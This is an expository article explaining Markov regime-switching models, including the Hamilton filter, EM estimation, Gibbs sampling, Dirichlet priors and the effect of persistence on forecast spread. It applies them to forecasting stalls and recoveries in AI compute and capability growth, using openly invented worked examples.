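# Markov regime-switching models for forecasting fast, stalled and disrupted AI progress

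## What a growth regime is and why it matters for AI forecasts

A Markov regime-switching model describes a quantity that grows at different average rates at different times. It divides the quantity's history into regimes, periods when growth has one average rate and one typical size of random variation, and assigns probabilities to switching from one regime to another. The economist James Hamilton introduced the standard version in 1989 to describe how the United States economy enters and leaves recessions, and economists now also use it for stock returns and interest rates. A forecaster could use it for AI to allow for a period in which progress slows or stops, and for a later one in which progress is faster than usual and makes up some of the loss.

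Forecasts of AI seldom have this structure. Many extend a single trend, with or without random noise. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, models total installed computing capacity as a single exponential that doubles every six months. A speaker on *AI in 2040*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, calls this method "the straight line approach to forecasting". Other forecasts depend on a stated condition. Epoch AI, using data up to May 2024, expected the computing power used for training to keep growing four- to fivefold a year "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs". Such a forecast covers only the futures in which its condition holds and gives no probability for the rest.

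Suppose that AI would reach some threshold in four years at its present pace, but progress immediately stops for two years. If it then resumes at the old pace, AI reaches the threshold after six years. If it resumes at twice the old pace, AI reaches the threshold after four years, as originally projected. The timing of the stall also matters. If it falls in the third and fourth years, AI reaches the threshold after five years, even if the pace then doubles. Adding more noise around a single trend is a poor way to model such stalls, because independent errors in successive quarters largely cancel out, while every quarter of a stall puts progress further behind the trend.

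### Growth in doublings

Compute and capability grow by multiplication, so forecasters work with logarithms. In base 2, the growth of a series X over one period is log₂X(t) − log₂X(t−1), which is the number of doublings in that period. A series that doubles every seven months completes 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings a year, which multiplies it by about 3.3. Doublings add across periods, so if a series normally doubles three times a year, a year without growth leaves it three doublings behind, at one eighth of the level it would otherwise have reached, regardless of its level when the stall began.

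Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is one of three obvious series a forecaster could choose. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 3 × 10²³ operations for OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020 to 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in March 2023, or six doublings in 34 months.

Time horizon, a measure of capability from the AI testing organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has the AI attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance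 of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works alone for two hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one capability score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each model has a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and the model's expected score depends on the difference between them. Capability on the paper's scale rises roughly in a straight line over time, and one unit corresponds to about 5.3 doublings of time horizon. Because the scale already behaves like a logarithm, a forecaster can model changes in the index directly.

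Training compute is an input and the other two series measure results, so a disruption may not affect all three at the same time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives one possible link between compute and time horizon. If time horizon follows a power law in effective training compute, halving the growth of research compute halves the growth of time horizon after some delay, while developers train and release their models.

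The estimated growth rate of time horizon depends on how one measures it. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. This is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 23 months, nearly four a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 130.8 days for the trend since 2023, or 2.8 doublings a year. The fitted trend is the safer guide because a comparison of two end points depends heavily on which models are used, and three doublings a year is a fair round number for worked examples. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so an apparent plateau above that level may only mean that the test has too few hard tasks.

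### Two regimes and a Markov chain

Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, starts from the simplest case, in which growth in period t is

y(t) = m(s) + e(t).

Here s is the regime in period t, m(s) is average growth in that regime, and e(t) is random noise with mean zero. For the American economy, the regimes are expansion, when average growth is positive, and recession, when it is negative. The regime follows a Markov chain, so the chance of each next regime depends only on the present one. A transition probability is the chance of moving from one given regime to another, or of staying in the same one, in one period.

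For AI, this example uses quarterly periods. The series gains 0.75 doublings a quarter (three a year) in the normal regime and 0.25 a quarter (one a year) in the disrupted regime. The transition probabilities here are illustrative, not estimated.

| Regime this quarter | Normal next quarter | Disrupted next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Disrupted | 0.125 | 0.875 |

The probability p of staying in a regime from one period to the next determines the average length of a stay, L, in periods. Every stay includes a first period. With probability p it continues, and because the chain depends only on the present regime, the expected remaining length is again L. So L = 1 + pL, which gives L = 1/(1 − p). The normal regime, with p = 0.95, therefore lasts 20 quarters on average, or five years, and the disrupted regime lasts eight quarters, or two years. A value of 0.95 is realistic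 for economies at least. Hamilton reports that when the committee that dates American recessions judged the economy to be expanding in one quarter, it judged the same of the next quarter 95% of the time.

Individual stays vary widely around these averages. One disruption in eight ends after a single quarter, and about a third outlast two years. The Markov assumption also implies that a disruption already two years old has an expected two years still to run, the same as a new one. This is hard to believe for a chip shortage that new factories will relieve on a known date. In such cases, a forecaster can let the transition probabilities depend on observed variables, an extension that Hamilton describes.

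Persistence measures how strongly the present regime predicts the next. With two regimes, it is the sum of the two staying probabilities minus one, which in the example is 0.95 + 0.875 − 1 = 0.825. The present regime's influence on the forecast shrinks by this factor every period. The chance of being in the normal regime a year from now is 85% if the present quarter is normal and 38% if it is disrupted. Further ahead, both figures approach 71%, the long-run share of normal quarters. If persistence were zero, the two rows of the table would be identical, and slow quarters, however common, would be scattered at random instead of clustered.

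The regime is a hidden state that the forecaster has to infer from the growth figures, usually while estimating the transition probabilities from the same data. Hamilton asks whether a recession might be only a string of bad shocks, which would make the division of history into good and bad periods arbitrary. He replies that some downturns seem to involve different forces. Innovation comes faster in some years than in others, but it is hard to say what a negative innovation would be, whereas a fall in demand across many sectors, together with a rapid rise in unemployment, can set off its own feedbacks. The same distinction applies to AI. A quarter with few notable model releases may be chance, but a blockade that cut off advanced chips would be a separate mechanism with its own typical duration, so the case for a distinct regime is much stronger there.

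### Four paths after the same bad event

Suppose a series normally doubles three times a year, but a bad event leaves it only one doubling higher after a year. At least four histories fit that observation.

The event may have caused a one-off jump, a sudden change in level after which growth continues at its old rate. In this case, the series drops by two doublings at once and then stays permanently eight months behind its old trend. Or the event may have caused a permanent break, a change in the growth rate that nobody expects to reverse. In this case, growth falls to one doubling a year, and the series falls another two doublings behind its old trend every year.

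In the third history, a disrupted regime ends with no catch-up. Growth slows to one doubling a year for two years and then returns to three, so the series stays four doublings, or 16 months, behind its original trend. In the fourth, the same disruption is followed by a recovery regime, in which growth exceeds its usual rate. Two years at five doublings a year close the gap.

| Path | Doublings after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years | Years to 12 doublings |
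|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 3 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| One-off jump | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 4.7 |
| Permanent break | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Disruption, no catch-up | 1 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 5.3 |
| Disruption, then recovery | 1 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 4 |

Frequent measurements would soon show the jump as a sudden fall. Such a fall is more plausible for installed compute, which a war can destroy, than for capability, since the best existing models normally remain in use. The permanent break and the two disruptions follow the same path for two years, so growth figures from inside the slowdown cannot distinguish them, but they reach twelve doublings at dates ranging from year four to year twelve. To tell them apart, the forecaster needs either a record of how earlier disruptions ended or an argument about the cause of this one.

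A permanent break is the limiting case in which the probability of staying in the disrupted regime is one. Catch-up requires a third regime that the chain can enter from the disrupted one. The gap closes exactly in the table because the numbers were chosen to close it. A plain Markov chain does not tie the length of the recovery to the size of the loss, so in a simulation some recoveries would stop short of the old trend and others would overshoot it.

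### Use of the method so far

Regime switching is an established technique, and the statistical package Stata has a standard command for it. The website Econbrowser has published estimated US recession probabilities every quarter since 2005, and Hamilton thinks they have been excellent at tracking the official recession dates. *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter* (2025) adapts the approach to psychology, where the regimes are states of individual people over time.

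AI forecasting has made little direct use of Markov-switching models. Eight searches of the web and of preprints in early December 2026 found no AI forecast based on an estimated one, though such a forecast may exist unpublished or under another name. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, observed that few people had tried to model AI progress at all. It singled out discontinuous progress as a challenge, and this is the difficulty a Markov-switching model would address.

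Some existing work is close to this idea. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models the AI market and produces boom-and-bust cycles when diffusion or investment is high, but these cycles come from chaotic dynamics rather than random switches between regimes. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) puts earlier histories of AI "summers" and "winters" on a common scale from +10 to −10, but does not estimate how likely a winter is to begin or end.

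*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits capability into a base component and a reasoning component, fits an S-curve to each, and predicts a plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Its model fits past time horizons more closely than METR's exponential does, but the paper acknowledges that the model has more parameters and that the comparison is not rigorous. METR's more basic objection to S-curves is that when the data cover only the early, rising part, small differences in the data produce very different ceilings. METR has also seen no evidence of slowing. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects the recent fast pace to give way to a slower one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of compute spending. This is close to a forecast of a regime change, since it gives a cause and a date, but it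 doesn't include a transition probability.

The Government Office for Science describes scenarios in which AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and allows for moves between them, but does not estimate their likelihood. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) produces probabilities by running many simulations with different parameter settings. It starts from METR's exponential trend and lets growth in compute and other inputs slow. A switching model would add uncertainty about when a disruption begins and ends in each simulation.

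One likely reason for the neglect is that there are too few episodes to study. To estimate how long disruptions last, a forecaster needs several that have ended. Postwar American data contain many recessions, whereas METR's series begins with models from 2019. Hamilton objected to treating breaks as fixed, one-time events because this ignores the tendency of downturns to recur. AI winters have also recurred, but they came before any of the models that METR has measured.

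## The switching model and how it is estimated

Forecasting with a switching model requires a value for every parameter and the current probability of each regime. A short calculation called the Hamilton filter gives the regime probabilities, and the usual methods of estimating the parameters all rely on it.

### The simple model and the original one

In the simple model from his 2016 survey, y(t) = m(s(t)) + e(t), Hamilton assumes that the noise e(t) is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and independent of the Markov chain. A low value caused by noise in one quarter therefore does not make a disruption more likely, though it may look like one. With two regimes, the model has five parameters: the two means, σ, and the probability of staying in each regime. A forecaster can add a sixth by giving each regime its own σ.

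Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, used a longer equation for the growth of postwar American output. It has four lagged terms, as in statsmodels' *Markov switching autoregression models*, a guide that replicates the 1989 results with a Python library:

y(t) − m(s(t)) = φ₁[y(t−1) − m(s(t−1))] + … + φ₄[y(t−4) − m(s(t−4))] + e(t).

Each bracket is the gap between growth in an earlier quarter and the mean of the regime in that quarter. The coefficient φ₁ is the share of last quarter's gap that carries over into this one. In AI, a negative φ₁ might arise if developers bring a release forward and leave the next quarter without one. The equation adds four lag coefficients to the simple model's five parameters, for a total of nine.

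The lags also lengthen the calculation, because expected growth now depends on the regimes in five successive quarters, which can occur in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Hamilton treats each combination as one regime of a larger Markov chain, so the filter works exactly as it does for the simple model. With a single lag there are four combinations, such as "disrupted now, normal before", and many of the transitions between them have probability zero because they would assign two different regimes to the same quarter.

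Hamilton shows that the best linear forecast is an ARMA(1,1), which combines last period's growth with last period's forecast error, because the present regime's influence shrinks by the same factor every period. A linear forecast, such as an ordinary regression on past growth, is simpler than the switching model, but it changes in proportion to every surprise, while the probability of a regime must stay between zero and one. If growth has long been normal, an exceptionally good quarter should barely change the forecast, because the forecaster was already nearly certain of the regime.

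### The filter step by step

The values in this example are invented. Growth averages 0.75 doublings a quarter in the normal regime and 0.15 in the disrupted regime, and σ is 0.3 in both. The staying probabilities are 0.99 and 0.91, so the normal regime lasts 100 quarters on average and the disrupted regime about 11, or nearly three years. Disruptions are rarer, longer and deeper than in the earlier example. Each quarter, the chain enters disruption with probability 0.01 if it is in the normal regime and leaves with probability 0.09 if it is in the disrupted one. In the long run it therefore spends 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%, of quarters in disruption. A forecaster who has no data yet can use this share as the initial probability of disruption.

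Now suppose that growth in the first quarter is only 0.2 doublings. The filter has three steps.

1. **Predict the regime.** This quarter is disrupted if the last one was and the disruption continued, or if the last one was normal and a disruption began. The chance is 0.10 × 0.91 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.10. It has not moved, because the calculation started from the long-run share.

2. **Weigh each regime by how well it explains the new figure.** The weight is the height of the normal curve at the observed growth, f(y | s) = exp[−(y − m(s))²/2σ²] / (σ√2π). Growth of 0.2 is 1.83 standard deviations below the normal mean and 0.17 above the disrupted one. The heights are 0.248 for the normal regime and 1.311 for the disrupted regime, so disruption explains the figure 5.3 times as well.

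3. **Rescale by Bayes's rule.** Predicted chance times weight is 0.90 × 0.248 = 0.223 for normal and 0.10 × 1.311 = 0.131 for disrupted. Dividing by their sum, 0.354, makes the two chances add up to one. The chance of disruption is 0.131/0.354, or 37%.

This 37% is the filtered probability and the starting point for the next quarter. If growth is again 0.2, the same steps raise it to 73%.

| | First slow quarter | Second slow quarter |
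|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of disruption | 10% | 34% |
| Chance × weight, disrupted | 0.131 | 0.450 |
| Chance × weight, normal | 0.223 | 0.163 |
| Sum | 0.354 | 0.613 |
| Filtered chance of disruption | 37% | 73% |

The predicted probability of a disruption in the second quarter is 34%, slightly below 37%, because a disruption may have ended in the meantime. If growth in the second quarter had been 0.75 instead, the filtered probability would have dropped to 7%.

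For forecasts further ahead, Hamilton gives a formula for two regimes. Expected growth k quarters from now equals the long-run mean plus the current gap from that mean multiplied by persistence to the power k. In this example, the long-run mean is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.69 doublings and persistence is 0.99 + 0.91 − 1 = 0.90. After two slow quarters, the average of the regime means, weighted by their filtered probabilities, is 0.31. The formula then gives forecasts of 0.35 doublings for the next quarter and 0.44 for the quarter four quarters from now.

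### The delay in recognising a regime

The example overstates how quickly the filter detects a disruption, because a forecaster who has just seen several years of normal growth would start well below 10%. After a long run of quarters at exactly 0.75 doublings, the filtered probability of disruption settles near 0.2%. The predicted probability for the next quarter is about 1.1%, almost all of which is the chance that a disruption begins in that quarter. From there, four quarters in a row at 0.2 doublings raise the filtered probability to 6%, 26%, 63% and 88%, so disruption becomes the more likely explanation only after nine months of slow growth.

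This caution is correct given the parameters. About one normal quarter in thirty has 0.2 doublings or fewer by chance, while a disruption begins in only one normal quarter in a hundred, so a single slow quarter after a long normal run is usually noise. A forecaster who reacted faster would raise many false alarms.

Less noisy measurements would make the delay much shorter. If σ were 0.15 instead of 0.3, the first slow quarter would raise the probability from about 1% to 89%. The noise includes errors in measuring capability as well as real variation in progress, so better tests would help even if progress remained as uneven. Late data add to the delay. A disruption that stops training runs today may not show in capability scores until the models from those runs would have been due.

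Later data also improve the estimate for earlier quarters, and economists call the revised figure a smoothed probability. After one slow quarter in the original example, the chance that that quarter was disrupted is 37%. If the next quarter is slow too, the smoothed probability for the first quarter rises to 73%, and if growth returns to 0.75 it falls to 11%. *Markov Switching Models* (Kole, 2010) sets out the procedure, which starts from the latest quarter and works backwards. At each step it multiplies the filtered probability of a regime by a correction, which is large if the regimes that usually follow that one now look more probable than the forecaster first predicted.

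Smoothed probabilities are the right ones for dating past disruptions. A forecast starts from the latest quarter, which has no later data, so the filtered probability is the best available. Hamilton waits for one more quarter of data before publishing each recession probability, as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

### Estimating the parameters

So far the parameters have been given. To estimate them, a forecaster uses the filter's output to measure how well any proposed set fits the data. The sum in the third step, 0.354 for the first quarter, is the probability density of the observed growth given all earlier observations. Multiplying these sums over all quarters gives the likelihood, which is the density of the whole series under the proposed parameters. For the two slow quarters, the likelihood is 0.354 × 0.613 = 0.217.

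Suppose instead that every quarter had a 10% chance of disruption whatever came before, so that persistence was zero. The predicted chance in the second quarter would again be 10%, and the likelihood would be 0.354 × 0.354 = 0.125. The persistent chain makes two slow quarters in a row 1.7 times as likely. Two quarters are too few to establish persistence, but maximum likelihood estimation makes many such comparisons using the whole series, to find the means, σ and staying probabilities that together make the observed data most likely. Programs work with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the long product into a sum.

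The likelihood sums over every possible history of regimes. Two regimes and 40 quarters give 2⁴⁰ histories, about 1.1 trillion. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, explains that the recursive calculation avoids listing them, so the work grows only with the number of quarters times the square of the number of regimes. For 40 quarters, this is on the order of 160 operations.

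#### The EM algorithm

If the forecaster knew which quarters were disrupted, estimation would be trivial. Mean disrupted growth would be the average over those quarters, and the staying probability would be the share of them that another disrupted quarter followed. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm applies the same arithmetic to uncertain regimes. It starts from guessed parameters and computes smoothed probabilities. A quarter with a 73% chance of disruption then counts as 0.73 of a disrupted quarter and 0.27 of a normal one, so that

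new disrupted mean = Σ P(t)y(t) / Σ P(t),

where P(t) is the smoothed probability of disruption in quarter t. The new staying probability is the expected number of moves from disrupted to disrupted, divided by the expected number of disrupted quarters from which a move could occur. With these new parameters the algorithm computes new smoothed probabilities, and it repeats the cycle until the likelihood stops rising.

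No cycle can lower the likelihood, so Kole recommends checking this to catch programming errors. Most of the improvement usually comes early. In an example from Estima, which publishes the statistics program RATS, a switching model of 514 months of American industrial production had a log-likelihood of −645.5 after one cycle, −587.2 after five and −585.9 after fifty.

#### When the best fit is the wrong one

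EM finds a peak of the likelihood, but not necessarily the highest one. Boldin re-estimated Hamilton's 1989 model on revised output figures for the same years. One peak was close to Hamilton's estimates and had a log-likelihood of −177.7. Two others fitted slightly better, at about −175.6, with much deeper recession regimes that seldom or never lasted beyond a quarter. In these two, the lag terms accounted for the persistence in growth from one quarter to the next, which Hamilton's estimates had attributed to persistent regimes. When Boldin extended the data by just two years, the peak near Hamilton's estimates disappeared.

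Two parameter sets can fit the past almost equally well but lead to different forecasts, such as a slump that lasts a year rather than a quarter. The standard precaution is to start the search from many different points. The statsmodels guide tries 20 random variations of its starting values in one example, and Kole suggests starting with staying probabilities of about 0.9 and with regimes that differ clearly. These steps help to find the estimates with the highest likelihood, but those estimates are not necessarily the most plausible. Boldin judged rival estimates partly by whether they stayed stable as the sample grew.

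A worse problem can arise if each regime has its own σ. The search can then assign a regime to a single observation, set the regime's mean equal to that observation and shrink its σ towards zero. The likelihood goes to infinity and the estimate is worthless. Such solutions are easy to spot and discard in a long series. They are harder to rule out in METR's series, which covers only about thirty quarters, because a single odd quarter could be the only candidate for a disruption. A common σ is much safer there.

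#### Gibbs sampling

Gibbs sampling is a Bayesian method that produces many plausible sets of parameters, whereas maximum likelihood produces a single best set. The forecaster first states a prior distribution, which describes the parameter values they consider plausible before seeing the data. The computer then alternates between two steps. It uses the current parameters to draw a random history of regimes, running the filter forwards and then drawing a regime for each quarter from the last back to the first. It then draws new parameters given that history, which is easy because every quarter has been assigned to a regime.

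After many rounds, values appear among the draws roughly in proportion to their probability given the data and the prior. Hamilton suggests discarding perhaps the first million draws and keeping the next million. A forecaster can then simulate the future once from each retained draw, so the forecast includes uncertainty about the parameters as well as about future regimes and noise.

The likelihood is the same if the "normal" and "disrupted" regimes exchange names and all their parameters, so the sampler may swap them midway, and an average over the draws would then mix the two. This problem is called label switching, and requiring mean growth to be higher in the normal regime usually prevents it. Song and Woźniak (2020), in *Markov Switching*, note that one can instead rely only on results that don't depend on the labels, such as forecasts of growth.

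### A third regime for recovery

Boldin found that a model of American output with three regimes (recession, normal expansion and rapid growth) was more robust than Hamilton's two-regime model. For AI, the third regime is recovery, which allows for catch-up growth. The matrix below keeps the earlier probabilities of staying in the normal and disrupted regimes, and its other entries are also invented. Each row gives the probabilities of the next regime given the current one, and adds up to one.

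| Regime this quarter | Normal next | Disrupted next | Recovery next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Disrupted | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| Recovery | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

The zero in the first row means that recovery can only follow a disruption. Two thirds of disruptions end in recovery and the rest go straight back to normal growth. A recovery has a 2% chance each quarter of relapsing into disruption. If growth in recovery averages 1.25 doublings a quarter, the average recovery, which lasts 6.7 quarters, gains 3.3 doublings relative to normal growth, half of the 6.7 that the average disruption loses.

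The filter has the same three steps as before, with three products to add up instead of two. To forecast the regime, write today's filtered probabilities as a row, π(t), and call the matrix P. One quarter ahead the probabilities are π(t)P, since each entry adds up the ways of arriving in that regime. Repeating the multiplication gives

π(t+k) = π(t)Pᵏ.

Expected growth is then the average of the regime means, weighted by these probabilities. The forecast below assumes that the present quarter is certainly disrupted.

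| Quarters ahead | Normal | Disrupted | Recovery | Expected growth (doublings a quarter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 14% | 69% | 16% | 0.42 |
| 8 | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.55 |
| 12 | 45% | 37% | 19% | 0.62 |
| Long run | 85% | 10% | 4% | 0.71 |

Few quarters would look like the averages in the last column. After two years, expected growth is 0.55 doublings, but actual growth is most likely to be close to 0.15 if the disruption continues, or well above 0.55 if it has ended. A forecaster should therefore keep the regime probabilities as well as the mean.

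A full matrix for N regimes has N(N − 1) free transition probabilities, because the last entry in each row follows from the others. Three regimes need six and four need twelve. Setting some to zero in advance leaves fewer to estimate, and long series sometimes support this. In the statsmodels guide, a model with low, medium and high variance is fitted to 732 months of stock returns, and the estimated probabilities of moving directly between low and high are practically zero. The AI record is much too short to reveal such a pattern, so the zero in the matrix above has to be justified by the meaning of the word "recovery".

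Testing how many regimes there are is also difficult because, if there is really only one, the transition probabilities have no true values to estimate.

### Transition probabilities that change

A constant 1% chance of disruption is implausible if chip deliveries have just collapsed. The usual remedy is to let the transition probability depend on an outside variable z through a logistic curve,

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(a + bz(t−1))]),

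which stays between zero and one whatever the value of z. If b is zero, the probability is constant.

Estima's example shows how large such effects can be. It re-estimates a model that the economist Andrew Filardo published in 1994. Estima says the original results contain clear errors. The outside variable is the previous month's growth in an index of leading economic indicators. In the estimated equation, a month of expansion has a 1.2% chance of being followed by recession if the index was flat, and a 6.5% chance if it had fallen by 1%. Letting both transition probabilities vary adds two parameters to the fixed model's nine and makes the observed data about 2,000 times as likely. But the index's effect on the chance of staying in recession remains uncertain, with a standard error more than half as large as the estimate, because, as Estima points out, it can be estimated only from the relatively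 few months of probable recession.

For AI, z could be growth in advanced chip deliveries or in funding for AI developers. Filardo (1998), in *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities*, states that the ordinary filter is valid if z is uncorrelated with the same period's hidden regime after accounting for observed growth. Forecasters often use last period's value of z to try to meet this condition, but Filardo warns that this fails if growth responds to the regime with a lag.

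AI capability probably responds with a lag, since models take months to train and release. If an export ban cuts chip deliveries in spring and capability scores slow in autumn, the drop in deliveries is already a symptom of the disrupted regime rather than an outside influence on whether it will begin. Funding has a similar problem, because investors may withdraw when they see the same slowdown that the filter is meant to detect. It is safer in such cases to model chip deliveries as a second observed series with its own mean in each regime. This takes more parameters, but it should shorten the delay in recognising a disruption, since deliveries would fall before capability scores slowed.

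Outside variables have another drawback in long forecasts, which is that the forecaster has to forecast them too. Estimating the chance of disruption in 2030, for example, would require forecasts of chip supply and funding in 2029. Song and Woźniak observe that models with varying probabilities often produce regime estimates similar to those of the simple model. An outside variable is most useful when it is known in advance, as with the scheduled opening of a chip factory.

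#### Time already spent in a regime

The probability of leaving a regime can also depend on how long it has lasted. In *Duration Dependent Transitions in a Markov Model of U.S. GNP Growth*, Durland and McCurdy extended Hamilton's filter to allow this and found strong duration dependence in recessions but not in expansions.

Suppose a disruption has a constant 9% chance of ending each quarter. It then has 11 quarters to go on average, however long it has already lasted. If the chance of ending is instead 1% after the first quarter, 2% after the second, and so on, the average length is similar, about 12 quarters, but a disruption that enters its fourth year has only about six quarters left on average. A rising chance of ending suits a chip shortage, and a falling one would suit a political ban that becomes harder to repeal as institutions adapt to it.

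To run the filter, the forecaster treats each combination of regime and age as a separate state and stops counting at some maximum age. If that maximum is 12 quarters, two regimes become 24 states. Lam (1997), in *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence*, let average growth depend on the age of the current phase, and let the chance of a switch depend on both that age and the length of the previous phase. With four lags and a maximum of 12 quarters for both durations, this would require 4,608 combinations. Modern computers can handle that easily, but the shortage of data is a harder limit, because the forecaster must now estimate a slope as well as a level for each transition probability.

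| Transition parameters to estimate | Two regimes | Three regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Constant probabilities | 2 | 6 |
| With one outside variable, or time in the regime | 4 | 12 |
| With chip supply and funding | 6 | 18 |
| With chip supply, funding and time in the regime | 8 | 24 |

These counts assume that every variable affects every transition. Ruling out direct moves from normal growth to recovery would lower the four figures for three regimes to 5, 10, 15 and 20. Hamilton recommends a simple chain with constant probabilities over elaborate models of the transitions, even for the postwar American economy, which had gone through 11 recessions by 2016. A forecaster of AI has much less data, and would do better to vary one probability for a stated reason than to estimate a whole row of the table.

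### Priors when transitions are few

Suppose a forecaster has observed 28 moves from one quarter to the next, all from normal to normal. The maximum likelihood estimate of the chance of disruption is 0/28, or zero, and a forecast based on it would exclude disruptions forever. Seven years of data cannot justify that conclusion, so the forecaster needs a way to include outside judgement, whether from economic history, earlier AI winters or a panel of experts.

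The usual prior for each row of the transition matrix is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. Its parameters work like counts of imaginary past transitions. If α(i,j) is the imaginary number of moves from regime i to regime j and T(i,j) is the observed number, the updated distribution is again a Dirichlet, with parameters α(i,j) + T(i,j). The average of this distribution gives the estimated probability of each move, which is that move's share of the row's total count. Since the regimes are hidden, the Gibbs sampler counts the transitions in each regime history it draws and updates the prior with those counts.

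The disrupted row of the matrix above could come from such a prior, based on three imaginary disruptions that lasted 33 quarters in total. Two ended in recovery and one in normal growth. The counts of moves from the disrupted state are therefore 1 to normal, 30 to disrupted and 2 to recovery, which give probabilities of 3%, 91% and 6%. If a real disruption then lasts eight quarters and ends in recovery, it adds seven moves to disrupted and one to recovery. The counts become 1, 37 and 3, and the probabilities become 2%, 90% and 7%. A forecaster with more confidence in the original judgement could multiply all the imaginary counts by ten, and the real disruption would then hardly change the estimates.

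For the normal row, the choice of prior matters more than the data. Suppose one forecaster's prior is equivalent to 100 imaginary quarters with one disruption, and another's to 100 with five. After the same 28 uneventful quarters, the estimated chance of disruption per quarter is 1/128, or 0.8%, for the first forecaster and 5/128, or 3.9%, for the second. Allowing for uncertainty about the true rate, the first would put the chance of at least one disruption over the next five years at 14%, and the second at 52%. Seven uneventful years are too little data to settle their disagreement, so each should publish the imaginary counts along with the forecast.

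## How persistence changes the spread of a forecast

Two forecasters may agree that a tenth of all quarters are disrupted, and agree on how slow progress is in those quarters, but still disagree widely about the next five years. If disrupted quarters fall at random, a typical five-year period contains about two of them. If they come in long runs, most five-year periods contain none and a few are mostly disrupted. Average growth is the same in both cases, but the forecast with long runs has a much wider spread.

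### The variance of total growth

The calculation uses the same invented parameters as the filter example: average growth of 0.75 doublings a quarter in the normal regime and 0.15 in the disrupted one, noise with σ = 0.3, and disruption in 10% of quarters. To vary persistence f while keeping that 10% fixed, the calculation sets the chance of entering a disruption to 0.1(1 − f) and the chance of leaving one to 0.9(1 − f). With f = 0.9, these are the 1% and 9% used before. The forecaster does not yet know the current regime and starts from the long-run shares, so expected growth is 0.69 doublings a quarter, or 13.8 over 20 quarters, at any persistence.

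Total growth over h quarters is the sum of h regime means and h noise terms. The noise terms are independent, so together they contribute hσ² to the variance. The regime means are correlated, because a disrupted quarter makes disruption more likely in nearby quarters.

The variance of the regime mean in a single quarter, V, is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6² = 0.0324, where 0.6 is the gap between the two means. If one quarter is disrupted, the chance that the quarter k periods later is also disrupted is 0.1 + 0.9fᵏ. The chance that both are disrupted is a tenth of that, or 0.01 + 0.09fᵏ. Independent quarters would give 0.01, so the excess is 0.09fᵏ, and multiplying it by 0.6² gives a covariance of Vfᵏ. *Moments of Markov Switching Models* (Timmermann, 1999) derives the general result for successive periods, in which the covariance is proportional to the sum of the two staying probabilities minus one.

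Among h quarters there are h − k pairs that lie k apart, and each pair enters the variance twice. The variance of total growth is therefore

hσ² + V[h + 2Σ(h − k)fᵏ], with k running from 1 to h − 1.

Summing the series gives

hσ² + V[h(1 + f)/(1 − f) − 2f(1 − fʰ)/(1 − f)²].

Dekking and Kong (2011), in *Multimodality of the Markov binomial distribution*, study the number of periods that a two-state chain spends in one state. Their variance formula contains the same bracketed expression when the chain starts from its long-run probabilities.

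With f = 0.9 and h = 20, the first term in the bracket is 380 and the second is 158, so the bracket equals 222. With f = 0, it equals 20. Persistence therefore multiplies the variance due to regimes by 11, to 7.2. The noise adds 1.8, so the total variance is 9.0 and the standard deviation is 3.0 doublings.

| Persistence | Average disruption (quarters) | Chance of no disruption in 20 quarters | Standard deviation, regimes alone | Standard deviation with noise |
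|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 12% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 34% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 74% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Approaching 1 | Unlimited | 90% | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Most of the widening happens at high persistence. Raising f from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.3 doublings to the full standard deviation, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 1.1. Persistence below zero would narrow the forecast, since each disrupted quarter would make the next one less likely to be disrupted. But the forecast can narrow only slightly when disruptions are rare. Even if every disruption lasted exactly one quarter, the standard deviation due to regimes would only fall from 0.8 to 0.7.

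These effects are hard to see in quarterly data. With f = 0.9, the correlation between growth in successive quarters is Vf/(V + σ²), or 0.24. In a series of thirty quarters, the usual margin of error is about ±0.36, so a forecaster could easily find no significant correlation and conclude that the quarters are independent. Yet regimes account for 80% of the variance in total growth over five years, because the small covariances between the 190 pairs of quarters are all positive and add up.

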